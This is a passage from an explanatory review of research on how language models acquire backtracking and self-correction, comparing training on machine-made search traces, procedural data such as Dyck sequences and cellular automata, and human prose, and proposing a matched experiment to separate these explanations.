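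The study doesn't test transfer between search orders. Training on depth-first traces gave Countdown scores about four to six points higher than training on breadth-first traces, and training on a mixture did about as well as training on depth-first traces alone. Part of the gap may come from the limit of 512 new tokens per answer. Within that limit, the depth-first solver reached the target on 48.6% of its test problems and the breadth-first solver on 46.5% of its own.

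A real test would give a model trained on breadth-first traces the opening of a depth-first trace. In the earlier game with 2, 3 and 5, the opening could stop just after both calculations from [3, 10] have missed the target. If the model then returned to the start and tried 2*3, it would have some ability to backtrack that doesn't depend on the search order it learned.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests one reason models may fail on longer searches. They shifted every token's position number by 16 or 64 without changing the text. In a model that learns a separate vector for each position, the shift changed more than a quarter of the choices of next move, and the success rate fell from 53% to about 13%. Another model used rotary encoding, which depends only on the distances between tokens, and none of its 94,278 choices changed. A model of the first type can therefore fail late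 in a long trace because familiar steps appear at unfamiliar positions, even if it has learned when to backtrack.

### Procedural data before text

Some researchers have tested much more distant transfer, from machine-made sequences to human language. They first train a model on procedural data, meaning the output of simple programs, and then on ordinary text, code or maths. The procedural data contains no search traces, but one kind, the Dyck sequence, resembles them. It is a string of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing partner, such as ([]{}). Depth-first search has the same structure, because each step down the tree corresponds to an opening bracket and each return to its closing partner.

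In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues found that pretraining two-layer transformers on Dyck sequences raised their accuracy at finding one item in a list of 30 labelled items from 10% to 98%. Shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit, so it depended on their structure. Other procedural data helped with other skills, as *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) had also reported. Models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that trained first on a small amount of procedural data (0.1% to 0.3% of tokens) needed only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much maths to reach the same loss as models that did not.

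Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models on grids of cells that change step by step according to a hidden rule. (Dan Lee, the first author, is not the Lee of *Know When to Stop*.) Each sequence has its own rule, which the model must infer from the earlier grids. After 164 million tokens of this training, models with 1.6 billion parameters reached 4% to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. After fine-tuning, the best-of-32 score on the school maths problems of GSM8K rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, and the best-of-4 score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

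Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, cast doubt on much of this. They reproduced one of the cellular-automaton results and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Rescaling some of the random starting weights alone then improved the model without procedural data by 9.0%, and the automaton data no longer gave an advantage. Jiang and colleagues had tried to rule out such an explanation by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which destroyed the benefit. The shuffling test shows that the weights had learned some structure, but not that the benefit would remain against a better-initialised baseline.

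With a good initialisation, Stern and colleagues still found a benefit from adding procedural training to a very small amount of text (50 or 100 million tokens), but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. When procedural data and text shared a fixed compute budget, the procedural data never lowered the final loss on text. Repeating the same 100 million tokens of text was a better use of the compute.

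Lee and colleagues found that automaton data worked better than an equal amount of ordinary text as the first stage of training. Stern and colleagues point to a possible flaw in such comparisons. Earlier studies restarted the optimiser between the two stages even when both used text, and in Stern and colleagues' tests this restart made the text-only model worse.

None of these papers measured backtracking or self-correction, so they don't show whether search traces would help a language model reflect. Stern and colleagues found that models began to forget the procedural data as soon as training switched to text. A model that learned backtracking from search traces might similarly lose the skill during later training on prose. Stern and colleagues prevented the forgetting by making procedural data 5% of every batch throughout training, but this did not clearly improve the models' predictions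 of text.

### What models pick up from human text

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* gives the most detailed account of how correction develops during ordinary pretraining. The researchers had OLMo-2 snapshots continue flawed solutions after the word "Wait,". They made these from correct worked solutions, some from existing datasets and others written by GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. For most datasets, they had a language model add small errors, such as a wrong sum or a faulty inference, that led to a wrong answer. They also checked that the text didn't reveal that the errors were planted.

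The models got steadily better at correcting mistakes as training went on. Across six datasets covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge, the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of pretraining compute averaged 0.76. On GSM8K it was 0.84, and the gain in accuracy came from answers that pointed out the mistake, while correct answers that didn't mention one became no more common.

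More training also makes a model better at maths, so a rising score doesn't by itself show better correction. Comparing prompts is more informative. Snapshots did far better after "Wait, I made a mistake" than with no prompt. When the prompt was only "Wait,", answers that acknowledged an error were right about as often as answers to the explicit prompt. So these models could often repair a planted error once they acknowledged it, and further pretraining made them acknowledge errors more often.

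The models' own errors were harder to correct. On GSM8K problems that every snapshot of the same size had got wrong, acknowledgement still correlated strongly with compute (0.75), but accuracy correlated only weakly (0.26). There were only 68 to 140 such problems per model size, but the models seem to have learned to write that something was wrong well before they could correct it.

Human text doesn't reliably produce the habit, though. In *Cognitive Behaviors*, Gandhi and colleagues found that even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters backtracked little. The small Llama that fell behind Qwen had started with a similarly low score on Countdown. After about 30 training steps, Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama's answers showed little checking or backtracking throughout training.

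Llama caught up when it was primed before reinforcement learning. Priming was a brief round of fine-tuning on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display these behaviours. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Priming with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone was not enough.

Those examples came from Countdown itself, so a further experiment that used general maths writing is better evidence of transfer. Gandhi and colleagues searched a collection of web pages about maths for documents that showed the behaviours, and assembled a second set that showed almost none. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. They then continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other, followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown.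 The version trained on the first set caught up with Qwen, while the control version improved only a little.

Base models also contain some of the machinery for backtracking before they use it. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned to reason. They ran the base model on the reasoning model's written solutions and recorded its internal activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activation to get a direction, a pattern they could add to either model's activations as it wrote.

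Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction closely resembles the one Ward and colleagues found in the reasoning model, and it doesn't simply make the word "wait" more likely. They conclude that fine-tuning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

The study covered only one pair of models, and the direction is often active when the model doesn't backtrack. The study also measured backtracking by counting words, so it doesn't show that the extra backtracks fixed anything.

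### A habit from prose, or a solution that varied training finds

One reading of this evidence is that human prose teaches a general habit of checking that search traces can't. People explain what went wrong in many kinds of work, whereas a solver leaves a branch only for the reasons its algorithm allows. The best evidence is the experiment with maths documents, because it varied the amount of checking in the text and included a control. The OLMo-2 snapshots broaden the evidence because they corrected planted errors in several subjects without training aimed at correction.

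The main objection is that much of this reflection corrects no errors. *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models correct only a very small share of their errors through self-reflection. When inserted prompts pointed to an early error, the models' later solutions often contained fake corrections or refusals to correct it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training on solutions with more reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate. It also varied, from none to all, the share of training solutions in which reflection corrected a wrong answer rather than only confirming a right one, and found no benefit from higher shares. Models trained on human text therefore struggle with their own errors much as models trained on planted errors do, though they write about errors in many more settings.

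The competing explanation is that any sufficiently varied training will teach a model to check its work, because checking helps with so many problems. The proof that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from reward alone shows that backtracking can be learned without prose or examples. Models trained from scratch can also have an internal signal about errors, much like the one in Llama. In the word-problem experiments, a probe could often detect when a model trained only on error-free solutions had started on a quantity too early.

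Qwen's behaviour late in its Countdown training fits this reading too. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. Its output had become more like a search trace, so the comments may have helped it learn the method without being essential to it.

But Qwen had learned from human text before it dropped the words, and nobody knows whether it would have found the method without that text. The proof covers a single task whose rules strongly favour backtracking. The experiments with procedural data also count somewhat against this reading, because each kind of data helped with particular skills and no general habit of checking appeared. However, they hardly tested the idea, since most used one kind of data at a time and none tested for checking.

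Models trained on web text can't show whether reflection transfers because it was learned from human prose or because the training data was varied, since web text is both. Separating the two explanations would require varied training data without prose, but most models trained from scratch on search traces were trained on a single puzzle.

### What confounds the comparison

| | Trained on machine-made traces | Trained on human text |
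|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 million to about 500 million parameters | Mostly 3 billion to 70 billion parameters |
| Variety of tasks | Usually one puzzle or type of problem | Maths, code, logic, general knowledge and much else |
| Data volume | Up to 52 billion tokens | 38 billion to 5 trillion tokens for OLMo-2 snapshots |
| Later reinforcement learning | In some experiments | None for OLMo-2 snapshots, but central for Qwen and Llama |
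| Source of reflective text | Programs, usually with no words for doubt | People, and often other language models |

Data volume is probably not the whole explanation. One OLMo-2 snapshot had trained on 38 billion tokens, about as many as the medium word-problem models. Given a flawed solution to a school maths problem, it wrote that 42.6 was not a whole number and restarted the solution step by step. But it had 7 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as the word-problem models, so its training took about 70 times as much compute.

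Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell where a behaviour came from. Qwen's final score on Countdown reflects both what it learned from text and what reward then strengthened. The OLMo-2 snapshots avoid this problem, but the same test wouldn't work on most trace-trained models because they never learned to read questions in English.

The machine-written text is the easiest confound to overlook. Claude wrote the examples that primed Llama, and Qwen rewrote the maths documents. Ward and colleagues studied a reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When Cai and colleagues extended their backtracking demonstrations to maths, another Qwen model supplied the errors and corrections. The "prose" in this debate was therefore often written by a model that had itself learned from people. Such text may be more regular than human writing and easier to learn from.

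Lee and colleagues came fairly close to a matched comparison, because they used the same number of tokens and the same compute for ordinary text and automaton data. But they then trained all of their models on text, and they measured perplexity and benchmark scores, not backtracking. No published experiment seems to match model size and data and then compare backtracking on a new task, although one could be easy to miss.

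An experiment comparing transfer from search traces with transfer from human prose would need at least three models of the same size, each trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. One would learn from human text old enough to contain no chatbot output, another from traces of a single puzzle, and a third from traces of many puzzles and many solvers. All three would then learn a new puzzle from correct solutions alone. Researchers could then count how many of its own mistakes each model corrected.

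If the model trained on many puzzles corrected its mistakes as well as the one trained on text, variety would be enough for backtracking to transfer. If only the text-trained model corrected its mistakes, prose would contribute something that variety does not. If no model did, the result would be harder to interpret, because training on solutions to the new puzzle that contain no corrections might have erased the habit of backtracking, much as the switch to text erased what models had learned from procedural data.
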